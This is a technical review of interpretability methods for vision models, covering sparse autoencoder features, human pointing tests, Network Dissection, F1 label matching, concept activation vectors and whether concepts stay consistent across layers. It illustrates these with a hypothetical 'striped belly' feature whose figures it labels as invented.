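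The features depend on the SAE. When the team kept only features with a counterpart in a second SAE, trained from a different random start, no model's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still scored highest. But their definition of a counterpart was lenient, requiring only a cosine above 0.5 between the two directions. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) applied a stricter test to DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its closest match in another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. The second change was close to the first for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. A rule for predicting which pairs would pass required similar encoder rows and a cosine of at least 0.96 between the directions.

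Paulo and Belrose (2025) found similar results for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. SAEs with different random starts shared only 30% of their features in one large dictionary. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest activations, the type Colin and colleagues used, varied more than the older ReLU type. A model's average score may still be fairly stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the unstable features of different SAEs tend to occupy the same regions of activation space even when their individual directions differ. Running the viewer tests on features from the second SAE would show whether the average scores of these six models are stable.

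A more basic limitation is that the comparison between supervised and foundation models uses only one supervised model of the right size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which are useful for a task but hard for people to understand. The set-up could also explain the difference. The team selected features by their importance for ImageNet categories and looked only at the last layer. In a supervised model, that layer comes just before the category labels, which people invented, so its features may be unusually easy to name. Repeating the tests at earlier layers, and with photographs from another collection, would help distinguish the two explanations.

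### Feeling sure and being right

DINOv2 had the highest confidence rating but the lowest pointing score. Its confidence rating was 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for ViT-B, and this difference is too small to show that people find DINOv2 especially convincing.

Viewers felt about as sure of DINOv2's features as of ViT-B's, but they understood DINOv2's much less well. A researcher who judged the two models by how clear their pictures seem would therefore see little difference between them.

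The ratings and the clicks come from different tests, so these numbers don't show that individual viewers were confident about their own wrong clicks. But the mismatch also appears within the naming test, where the same people gave the ratings and wrote the descriptions. DINOv2's plausibility there was the second lowest of the six. Colin and colleagues also show individual features that viewers named confidently but poorly, and others that they named well but with little confidence.

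Viewers' confidence is sometimes informative. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, viewers were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with feature visualizations. The experiments compared two kinds of picture for the same network, and confidence may be a better guide for that than for comparing models.

DINOv2's features probably seem so clear because a set of top-activating images can share an obvious subject even when the feature depends on evidence spread across the scene, though nobody has tested this. A viewer shown nine photographs of dogs on lawns can easily answer "dog", but can't tell from them whether the head, the legs or the grass matters, and must choose one to click. Asking viewers to rate their confidence after each click as well would show whether they notice this problem when they have to choose.

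### What goes with a high score

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of a model that predict how well people understand its features. One was locality, meaning how concentrated the heat maps are. For a map $x$ with $n$ pixels, they used

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a map of four pixels, equal values everywhere give 0, a single non-zero pixel gives 1, and two equal non-zero pixels give 0.59. The two pixels may be neighbours or at opposite corners, since the formula ignores position.

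Another property was how closely a model's similarity judgments matched people's. In a typical test, people see three images and pick the odd one out, and researchers count how often the model picks the same image. Coarse comparisons involve different kinds of things, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine comparisons involve small differences, such as those between two species of butterfly. Each number below is a correlation across the six models, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

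| Property of the model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS data) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Coarse similarity (Levels data) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS data) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity (Levels data) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Relying on the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
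| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Outlining objects | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability correlates with locality and coarse similarity, and that it is unrelated to how well a model performs. Six models are too few to support the claim about performance. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to count as significant, so a fairly strong relationship can easily go undetected. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and pointing runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, which is compatible with a steep trade-off between accuracy and interpretability or with none. The data do rule out a strong tendency for more accurate models to be easier to understand.

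The positive findings are fragile too. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports the same 0.84 correlation between pointing and coarse similarity. Its pointing scores, from 228 participants, match those in the longer paper almost exactly, so it appears to report the same clicks and not independent confirmation. But it also lists each model's similarity score, so the correlation can be recomputed. The longer paper describes its correlations as Spearman, which use only the models' ranks. The published numbers give a Spearman correlation of 0.77, which would arise by chance about 10% of the time. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives the reported 0.84, so that is probably what the team computed.

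A tiny change in the scores can also affect the correlation. The longer paper gives CLIP 79.7 and DINOv3 79.6, while the abstract rounds DINOv3 up to 80. The rounding swaps the two models' ranks and lowers the Spearman correlation from 0.77 to 0.60.

Locality has the strongest correlations, but it and the pointing score are both measured with RISE maps. If RISE worked poorly on some model, the maps might be noisy and spread out, so the model would get a low locality score and its viewers would lose points for sensible clicks. The pointing score's formula doesn't create the correlation by itself, since it penalizes concentrated maps more. Locality's correlation with plausibility is also reassuring because nobody scores the descriptions against a heat map, although viewers do see the maps in the panel they study.

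One way to avoid both problems is to compare features within a single model. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measure locality without RISE. They crop an image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and check whether a feature's activations stay on the same content. In CLIP, most features' activations do, but those of separate groups of features move, which indicates that these features depend on the wider context. Comparing viewers' scores for the two kinds of feature would give hundreds of data points instead of six.

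### Changing a model on purpose

The workshop study by Colin and colleagues comes closer to testing causes. It compares DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on people's fine-grained similarity judgments. The team analysed clicks from 119 participants.

| Model | Fine similarity (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 71.2 |
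| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 with further training | 95.5 | 77.0 | 86.8 |

Further training on fine similarity raised the pointing score by 15.6 points, yet in the six-model study fine similarity had no positive relationship with pointing. Both results can be right, because the six models varied little in fine similarity (83.5% to 87.8%), so a relationship would be hard to detect among them, while the retrained model scored far outside that range. The researchers also noticed that the retrained model's features were confined to smaller regions and looked less rich, so locality may be what helped the viewers.

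Accuracy fell by 7 points, so there looks to be a trade-off, at least in this case. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, may show how to avoid it, since it is about as accurate as DINOv2. However, its 7-point advantage on pointing wasn't statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between images. That is a reason to be cautious about gaps of similar size in the larger study.

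### Pointing at stripes

The pointing test can show what viewers have learned about feature S if the new photographs separate the two candidate descriptions. The researcher chooses some photographs of birds with striped bellies and others of birds with plain bellies, where the heat map of S peaks on barred wings, reeds or a fence. One group of viewers studies the top nine images, and another studies nine images drawn from all four bands of activation. Both groups see the heat maps. Each viewer then describes S and rates their confidence. All the results are invented.

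| | Top nine images | Nine images from all bands |
|---|---|---|
| Median pointing score, striped belly | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Median pointing score, stripes elsewhere | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Most common description | "striped belly" | "stripes" |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 3.7 |

When the stripes were not on the belly, viewers who had seen the top nine images still mostly clicked there. The other group, who had seen a more varied set, felt less sure but clicked on the stripes wherever they were. If the researcher had used viewers' confidence to decide which nine images to publish, the choice would have been the top nine, which led to less accurate clicks.

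## Comparing features with attributes that people have labelled

Testing features with viewers is slow. At the 100 answers per feature used for S, a dictionary of 7,680 features would need 768,000. A program can instead compare every feature with labels that people have already supplied.

### Network Dissection

Most later work on label matching builds on the method of Bau and colleagues. They merged five data sets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts of objects and whole scenes. People had labelled most of the concepts pixel by pixel. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program added the colour labels.

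For each unit, the method records the activation at every location in every image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed. It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels that unit $k$ marks in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set that people labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

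$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, people labelled 1,600 as "wheel", and 100 pixels are in both sets, the IoU is 100/2,500 = 0.04, although 90% of the marked pixels are not on a wheel. The IoU threshold can't be much higher, because the first threshold limits each unit to marking 0.5% of locations. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.1, even if every pixel the unit marks is correct.

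A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. Changing the cut-off changes this number, but Bau and colleagues report that it does not change the ranking of the networks. The count is therefore better evidence for comparing layers or networks than for claiming that a particular unit detects wheels.

This is the count that fell by 80% when Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of AlexNet. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

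The rotated network's next step undoes the rotation, so the network arguably still contains the original units. To address this, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the later layers from scratch in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. Accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. Later layers can evidently learn about as well from activations that match few concepts, so a network's accuracy doesn't show how readable its units are.

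The experiment compared units only with random directions, not with carefully chosen ones such as those in a learned dictionary.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing online raters 15 strongly activating images for a unit, with the active patches highlighted, and asking whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study. The percentages cover only units for which raters had accepted a human description.

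| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that people could describe | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human phrase accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The gap between the last two rows gives a rough idea of how much a fixed vocabulary limits the labels. It is 45 percentage points in the first layer and 20 in the last. Early units respond to simple patterns, for which Broden has only 11 colours and 47 textures. Textures remain a problem in the last layer, where raters accepted 96% of the human phrases for texture units but only 39% of the automatic labels.

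People could describe many units that the labels didn't fit, which supports Colin and colleagues' objection that matching a label isn't the same as being understandable. The table also gives some support to Klotz and colleagues' reply that labels record what people reliably notice. A second group of raters accepted most of the human phrases, so people largely agree about what these patches show.

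The labels may be wrong or more specific than the feature. Klotz and colleagues looked at the four bird photographs that most activated the features matched to "orange upperparts". All four birds were orange, but three didn't have the label because the orange was on their undersides. For "striped breast", one clearly striped bird didn't have the label, so a correct response lowered the feature's score.

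### A good label for the top images only

The raters saw only strongly activating images, so their approval doesn't show that a label fits images that activate a unit less strongly. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined an AlexNet unit that would count as a monarch butterfly detector by the standard of some earlier work, because 59 of its 60 top-activating images were monarchs. But of the 1,241 monarchs in the data set, 95% activated the unit less strongly than its top 60 images did, and 72 didn't activate it at all. When the threshold was low enough to catch most of the monarchs, about 99% of the images above it weren't monarchs.

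Gale and colleagues also looked at the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three newer networks. None met the earlier standard, which requires at least three quarters of a unit's top 60 images to belong to one class. This comparison is a little unfair, because each photograph had only one class label, whereas Broden labels every pixel. A street scene containing a bus could count as an error if its label was "traffic light". The single labels are less likely to explain the butterfly result, since a monarch is usually the subject of its photograph.

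Gale and colleagues accept that whether a unit counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. The monarch unit does not meet one standard they consider reasonable: at some threshold, a detector should respond to most images of its object, and most of the images it responds to should show that object.

### Precision, recall and F1

The standard that Gale and colleagues describe combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a feature's active images that have the label, and recall is the share of labelled images on which the feature is active. The F1 score is high only when both are:

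$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why neither precision nor recall is enough on its own, though it uses the two terms the other way round from this report. Suppose a unit is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision but an F1 score of 0.67, and "dog" has perfect recall but an F1 score of 0.80. The correct label, "pet", has an F1 score of 1.

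The team then tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a correct label's entries, or by adding false entries at random until there were twice as many. A useful measure should fall in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including F1 and IoU. Precision never fell when the team added false entries. A check that uses only top-activating images, like the one with the online raters, measures only precision.

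For feature S, the researcher uses a second collection of 5,000 bird photographs, in which people have labelled 1,000 with "striped belly". S counts as active on a photograph if it is active on at least one patch. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Labelled "striped belly" | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S active | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| S inactive | 400 | 3,800 | 4,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

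Precision is 600/800 = 0.75, recall is 600/1,000 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. For comparison, a feature active on every photograph would have an F1 of 0.33.

S has a precision of 0.75 here, whereas only about 23% of the photographs that activated it in the earlier sample showed striped bellies. S can behave in exactly the same way in both collections and still produce this difference, because striped bellies are much more common in the second. In the second collection, S is active on 60% of the striped bellies and 5% of the other photographs. If only 240 of the 10,000 photographs in the first collection showed striped bellies, then at the same rates S would be active on 144 of them and on 488 others, so its precision would be 23% and its F1 only 0.33. An F1 score therefore depends on both the feature and the collection, and scores from different collections aren't comparable.

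The score also depends on what counts as active. Klotz and colleagues count anything above zero, so a faint response matters as much as a strong one. If S counted as active only at 6 or above in the first collection, about 70% of the photographs where it was still active would show striped bellies, but S would miss most of the striped bellies it had found before. Oikarinen and colleagues found that plain correlation, which uses the strength of the activation, was better than F1 at picking out the correct description of units with known functions. Klotz and colleagues ignore strength because they don't want to reward a feature that represents one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active.

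### Starting from the label

An SAE produces features first, and the researcher looks for labels afterwards. A concept activation vector (CAV) starts from the label and looks for a direction. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, credit the method to Kim and colleagues (2018) and describe it as follows. The researcher collects some images that show a concept and some that don't, and records their activations $a$ at one layer. A linear classifier then looks for a direction $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

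$$a \cdot v + b > 0$$

for the images with the concept, and not for the others. The direction $v$ is the CAV. The separation is rarely perfect, and accuracies of 80% to 95% are typical.

Researchers then use the CAV to test whether the concept affects the model's output. For each photograph of a class, they compute how the output for that class would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$:

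$$S(x) = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

where $h(a)$ is the class output as a function of the layer's activations. The share of photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive is called the TCAV score. If 90% of siskin photographs have a positive value for a "stripes" CAV, the score is 0.9, and the researcher compares it with the scores of CAVs made from random images.

The calculation shows that the output is sensitive to a direction. Researchers name that direction after the images they used to find it, and those images may differ in more than one way. Suppose a layer has one unit for stripes and one for streambanks, each either 0 or 1. In the researcher's collection, 80% of the striped birds and 20% of the plain ones are on a streambank. A simple way to get a CAV is to subtract the plain birds' average activations from the striped birds', which gives (1, 0.6). A plain bird on a streambank then scores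 0.6 on the "stripes" CAV. Here a classifier could learn to ignore the streambank, but when stripes are hard to detect from the activations, using the streambank makes its predictions more accurate.

Nicolson and colleagues call such a CAV entangled. To demonstrate the effect, they trained one model on images with every combination of colour and shape, and another on images where only triangles could be red. In the second model, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar than in the first. "Red" also received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle", which is defined without reference to colour. The model correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it can't have required them to be red, but it might still have used red as evidence that a shape was a triangle.

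### The skin-lesion case

Entanglement is harder to spot when the results look sensible. Nicolson and colleagues re-created part of a study in which Yan and colleagues used CAVs to examine a skin-cancer model. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for features that doctors look for, such as regular and irregular patterns of blood vessels. Each CAV used 70 images of the concept.

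With random images as the contrast, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, which gave little reason to trust the CAVs. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the contrast images were instead ones that doctors had labelled as not having the structure at all. The TCAV scores were consistent across many layers and agreed with medical knowledge, since irregular structures generally made the model more likely to predict melanoma.

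The concept activation vector (CAV) for regular blood vessels was more similar to the CAV for irregular blood vessels than to any other, even though the two concepts are opposites. The cosine between them was 0.11, while the regular-vessel CAV's cosines with all the other concepts were zero or negative. This is probably because both CAVs had the same contrast images, with no visible vessels, so each partly represented the presence of blood vessels. The pattern disappeared with random contrast images.

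With a cosine of only 0.11, the two directions are nearly perpendicular. The evidence is that the supposed opposites were each other's closest match, which also happened for other pairs. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret these TCAV scores, even though they look right. Someone who checked only whether the scores made medical sense would have accepted them.

The images used for an audit can also introduce a second concept into the results when the model has learned nothing about it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer model on images without a microscope-lens artefact. They then added the lens to test images, increasingly often to those showing melanoma. A linear probe, which like a CAV classifies images from a layer's activations, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and this share grew with the correlation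 between the lens and melanoma in the test images. An equal split among the 18 concepts and diagnoses would have given the lens less than 6%. Two kinds of CAV also assigned it substantial importance throughout.

Their own method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts together and measures how much of the variation in a layer each one explains after accounting for the others. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. However, ICON can only account for labelled concepts. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared part to the stronger one. This is a sensible convention, but it can't show which concept the model uses if the two almost always occur together.

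Another remedy is to train all the CAVs together, with a penalty for directions that aren't perpendicular. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) tried this on photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties often occur together. Adding the ordinary "necktie" CAV to an image generator's activations could also add a moustache. With the penalty, the directions became almost perpendicular and still separated the labelled images nearly as well. This helps when someone wants to change one attribute at a time. But perpendicular directions aren't necessarily correct, and too strong a penalty would produce directions that have little to do with their labels.

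The contrast images for a "striped belly" CAV should show plain birds in the same surroundings as the striped ones. The researcher should also compare this CAV with a "streambank" CAV from the same layer. If the two CAVs are similar, the similarity between S and the "striped belly" CAV is weak evidence that S represents stripes.

### Matching several SAE features to one attribute

Klotz and colleagues applied label matching to SAEs trained on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. They used two image collections, CUB (312 labelled attributes of birds) and COCO (80 kinds of object in everyday scenes). For each attribute, they first found the single feature with the highest F1. Because SAEs often split a concept across several features, they also allowed up to three features to represent each attribute.

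Their procedure picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the labelled images on which that feature is active, and looks for another feature that matches the remaining images. It stops after three features, or earlier if adding another would not improve the group's F1 score. The group counts as active on an image if any of its features is active. The version they recommend gives precision more weight than recall when choosing each feature, because later features can add images that earlier ones missed but can't remove images that earlier ones wrongly included.

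S misses 400 striped bellies. Suppose the dictionary also has a feature for striped sparrows, active on 300 of those 400 and on 100 unlabelled photographs where S is inactive. One or the other feature is then active on 900 labelled and 300 unlabelled photographs. Precision stays at 0.75, recall rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.82. In this case S is an incomplete feature for striped bellies rather than a poor one.

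The groups matched attributes better than single features did for all four types of SAE. The improvement depends on choosing features that complement one another. In one SAE with 256 features trained on COCO, taking the ten features with the highest individual scores gave an F1 of 0.08 after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE, and the step-by-step procedure gave 0.34 on the same measure. Grouping can't repair every case where an attribute is split across features, though. If one feature stands for stripes and another for bellies, a group that is active when either one is will include striped wings and plain bellies. Finding only striped bellies would require both features to be active at once.

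Even the groups scored well below a supervised probe, a classifier that Klotz and colleagues trained on CLIP's output for each attribute. CLIP's output therefore contains much of the information about the attributes, but the SAE doesn't isolate it in one or a few features. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probe learns from labels that the SAE never gets and, like a CAV, can use anything that goes along with an attribute. Part of its higher score might come from backgrounds or other attributes of the same species.

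### Changing one attribute at a time

A high F1 shows that a feature and an attribute occur together. To find out whether the feature responds to the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. The bird set, synCUB, contains 2,933 pairs. In one pair, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while the pose, species and background stay the same. The COCO set, synCOCO, contains 2,534 pairs in which the editing model removed one kind of object from a scene.

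The score, called TAPAScore, compares how often the matched features are active before and after the edit. If $\Delta_{add}$ is the change in that rate when the edit adds the attribute and $\Delta_{rem}$ is the change when the edit removes it, then

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

The maximum is 2, for features that are always off without the attribute and always on with it. For synCOCO, where the edits only remove things, the maximum is 1.

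Better matching often went with a better response to edits, but not always. The dictionaries tested had 128 to 4,096 features. For the SAE type that keeps a fixed number of features per image, trained on CLIP's output for birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for all four SAE types before levelling off, while the response to edits eventually declined for three of them.

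A larger dictionary contains more candidate features, and the procedure picks those that best fit the labels in one collection. Some may fit because they respond to something else that happens to appear with the attribute in that collection. That would explain why matching improves while the response to edits gets worse, although the experiments don't test this directly.

Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but with DINOv2 the declines were mostly milder, and one type of SAE responded best to edits of birds at the largest sizes. It therefore seems safer to measure how a given dictionary responds to edits than to adopt a particular size. That applies to S too, whose dictionary is larger than any they tested.

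The edits also contain errors. Reviewers rejected about 11% of the synCUB pairs that had passed an automatic check. In about 21% of cases on synCUB, features matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed also switched on or off. The team considers this rate low, but it is high enough to matter when a feature responds only weakly.

### What the edits reveal about S

The researcher makes two sets of edited pairs for S. One adds stripes to plain bellies, and the other removes them from striped ones. (The results are invented.)

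| Edit | S active before | S active after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add belly stripes | 10% | 30% | +0.20 |
| Remove belly stripes | 70% | 50% | −0.20 |

The TAPAScore is 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.4 out of a possible 2. A score of 2 was unlikely because S is inactive on many striped bellies. A more realistic standard is for edited birds to activate S as often as birds that really have or lack the stripes. The rate would then rise from 10% to 70% in the first row and fall from 70% to 10% in the second, giving a score of 1.2, three times the actual score.

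Stripes therefore have some effect on S, but two thirds of the difference between striped and plain birds remains after the edit. Something else in the photographs probably accounts for much of the remainder. It could be the streambank, if most of the striped birds perch there, or the shape of the species with striped bellies. The F1 of 0.67 couldn't reveal such a confound, because the stripes and whatever accompanies them appear together in ordinary photographs.

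Stripes elsewhere on the bird are a less likely explanation. They could account for the 50% in the second row by keeping S active after the belly stripes are gone. But they can't explain why S is still inactive 70% of the time in the first row, where the bird now has belly stripes, because a feature that responded to stripes anywhere should have responded to those.

Before attributing the result to a confound, the researcher has to rule out poor editing, since the added stripes might be too faint or too regular to activate S. One check is to have the editing model redraw a striped bird's belly with the same stripes. If S often switches off, the editing is at least partly responsible. If S stays on, the next step is to keep the bird the same and change its surroundings, replacing the streambank behind striped birds with a lawn and putting plain birds on the streambank.

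## Checking whether a concept keeps its meaning from layer to layer

Replacing the streambank with a lawn would show what feature S responds to, but only in the layer where the researcher found it. A claim that "the model represents striped bellies" covers every layer, and the layers compute different things. Early units mostly match colours and textures, while late units match objects more often. The advantage of dictionary directions over units also grows with depth. A direction's coefficients apply to one layer's units, so they need not mean the same thing in another layer. To follow a concept through the model, a researcher has to find its direction again in each layer, and these directions may not all represent the same thing.

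Many studies look at only one layer. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which examines models that predict where species live, used one layer per model, either the last block before pooling in a convolutional network or the second layer in a small transformer. It computed its concept scores 500 times, which measures how noisy the scores are at that layer but not whether they would differ at another layer.

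### Following a direction into a later layer

Nicolson and colleagues define what it would mean for a concept to stay the same. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns the activations $a_1$ of an earlier layer into the activations $a_2$ of a later one. The concept's directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the two layers are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

The left side takes a step towards the concept in the earlier layer and then uses the network to compute the later layer, while the right side takes the step directly in the later layer. If both end at the same point, the two steps have the same effect on everything the model computes afterwards.

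A single ReLU can prevent a step along a concept's direction in one layer from matching a fixed step $v_2$ in a later layer. Take $f(a) = \max(0, a)$ and a step of 1. Starting from $a = -2$, the output stays at 0, but starting from $a = 1$, it rises from 1 to 2, so $v_2$ would have to equal both 0 and 1. A smaller step doesn't help, because a step of 0.01 changes the output by 0 from the first starting point and by 0.01 from the second. The effect of moving towards "stripes" in an early layer therefore depends on the image, while a direction in the later layer has to be the same for all images.

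Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, exact consistency requires $f$ to be the sum of a linear function and a periodic function with period $v_1$. For example, $f(a) = a + \sin(2\pi a)$ increases by 1 whenever $a$ increases by 1. A network could in principle learn such a function, but it's hard to see why its period would match the CAV for stripes.

Since exact consistency is so unlikely, the useful question is how large the mismatch is. The consistency error measures it:

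$$\epsilon = \lVert f(a_1 + v_1) - (a_2 + v_2) \rVert$$

Nicolson and colleagues scaled each step to about 1% of the average length of the layer's activations, to keep the result close to what real images produce. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they compared the error for the ordinary "striped" CAV in the later layer with the errors for three alternatives: a direction optimised to minimise the error, a CAV trained to separate two sets of random images, and a random direction.

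The optimised direction still left an error. Different starting points led to nearly the same error, so it is probably the lowest possible. The ordinary CAV had a larger error than the optimised direction but a smaller one than the random directions. The "striped" directions in neighbouring layers are therefore related but not equivalent, and the usual way of finding CAVs doesn't find the closest match.

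The error also varies with depth. In the ResNet50, it fell through the third stage and rose again at the start of the fourth. Ranking the layers by error gave roughly the same order for every kind of direction, including random ones, so the order probably has more to do with how strongly each layer transforms its input than with stripes.

In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) measured the consistency error across the layers of a vision transformer fine-tuned to sort small photographs into ten categories. A concept boundary vector is an alternative to a CAV that represents the difference between two concepts, such as aeroplanes and birds. An algorithm pairs activations from the two categories that are close neighbours across the boundary, and each pair gives a direction from one category to the other. The boundary vector is the direction most similar to these on average. Between layers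 10 and 11, boundary vectors usually had a lower consistency error than CAVs.

Across the whole transformer, the error peaked at layers 5 and 6 and was lowest in the late layers. A classifier could already separate the categories fairly well at layer 6, so accuracy alone reveals little about what the remaining layers do. Walker suggests that the middle layers form finer distinctions, which later layers refine. This is a guess, and the peak might also appear for random directions. By Walker's formula, the steps were also as long as an average set of activations, about a hundred times the relative size that Nicolson and colleagues used, so they may have produced activations that no photograph would.

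### When layers give contradictory scores

A mismatch between directions matters most when it changes a conclusion. The conclusion is often a TCAV score, the share of a class's photographs for which a small step along the CAV raises the output for that class. The score ignores the size of each change. If a step raises the output by 0.01 for six of ten photographs and lowers it by 5 for the other four, the score is 0.6, which looks like a mild positive influence.

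To compare a concept's CAVs with random CAVs, Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and layer, using the same concept images but different random contrast images. They call the random CAVs' average score the null, which is often close to 0.5. If the concept's average score differs significantly from the null, a higher score indicates a positive influence and a lower score a negative one.

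The chain rule shows why layers can disagree. If $J$ holds the slopes of $f$ for a given image, then

$$\nabla h_1(a_1) \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_2(a_2) \cdot (J v_1)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ compute the class output from the earlier and the later layer. Testing $v_1$ in the earlier layer is the same as testing $Jv_1$ in the later one, and $Jv_1$ changes from image to image. The later layer's own test uses $v_2$ for every image. Unless these directions happen to line up, the two scores answer different questions.

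Nicolson and colleagues found several contradictions between layers. In a six-layer network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in the fourth layer and a negative one in the fifth. Failure to detect the concept doesn't explain this, because their CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer they tested. The positive score is more suspect, since a cross isn't evidence for a red square. In the ResNet50, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer they tested but appeared to have none in earlier layers, although the CAVs were over 96% accurate throughout.

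In the skin-cancer model, a ruler in the photograph counted towards melanoma in one layer and against it in a later one, and the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than a percentage point. This example is weaker than it looks because the later layer was the network's last block. No nonlinear step follows that block, so the slopes are the same for every photograph and a single CAV can only score exactly 0 or 1. The same researchers leave out the last block when they study the ImageNet model.

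To find out how common such conflicts are, they count the layers with scores above the null. If $p$ is the share of layers above it, the layer consistency score is

$$S = |2(p - 0.5)|$$

The score is 1 when all the layers are on the same side and 0 when they split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for 96 combinations of concept and class in the ResNet50. Eight layers placed on either side at random would average about 0.27, so the layers mostly agree. But 23% of the combinations for the artificial images and 14% for the ResNet50 scored 0.5 or less, so a researcher who tests one layer can't safely assume that the others would agree.

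This measure considers only which side of the null a score is on. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses the scores themselves, subtracting the difference between two layers from 1 and averaging over concepts:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \big(1 - |\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,1} - \mathrm{TCAV}_{c,2}|\big)$$

Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are on the same side of a null of 0.5 but have an agreement of only 0.52, whereas scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are on opposite sides but have an agreement of 0.98. Reporting both the agreement and whether the scores fall on the same side of the null avoids treating a trivial difference as a contradiction or a large difference as a match.

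Some of the disagreement may be noise. *α-TCAV* (2026) notes that scores vary even at a fixed layer, because both the photographs and the images used to train the CAV are samples. The inventors of the method therefore recommend averaging over several random sets, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). But noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that most layers gave similar results for the concept "dog", but several late layers showed no clear rise for dog classes. It advises against choosing a layer by the accuracy of its classifier alone.

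### A defect, or different parts of a concept

In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) treat the inconsistency as a defect to repair. In their example, the concepts "dotted" and "zigzagged" score highly for the class "zebra" at some layers. Their method compresses the CAVs from all the layers to a common size, trains a network to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together, and merges them into one global vector. It then converts this vector back into a direction for each layer, and they use these directions to compute TCAV scores.

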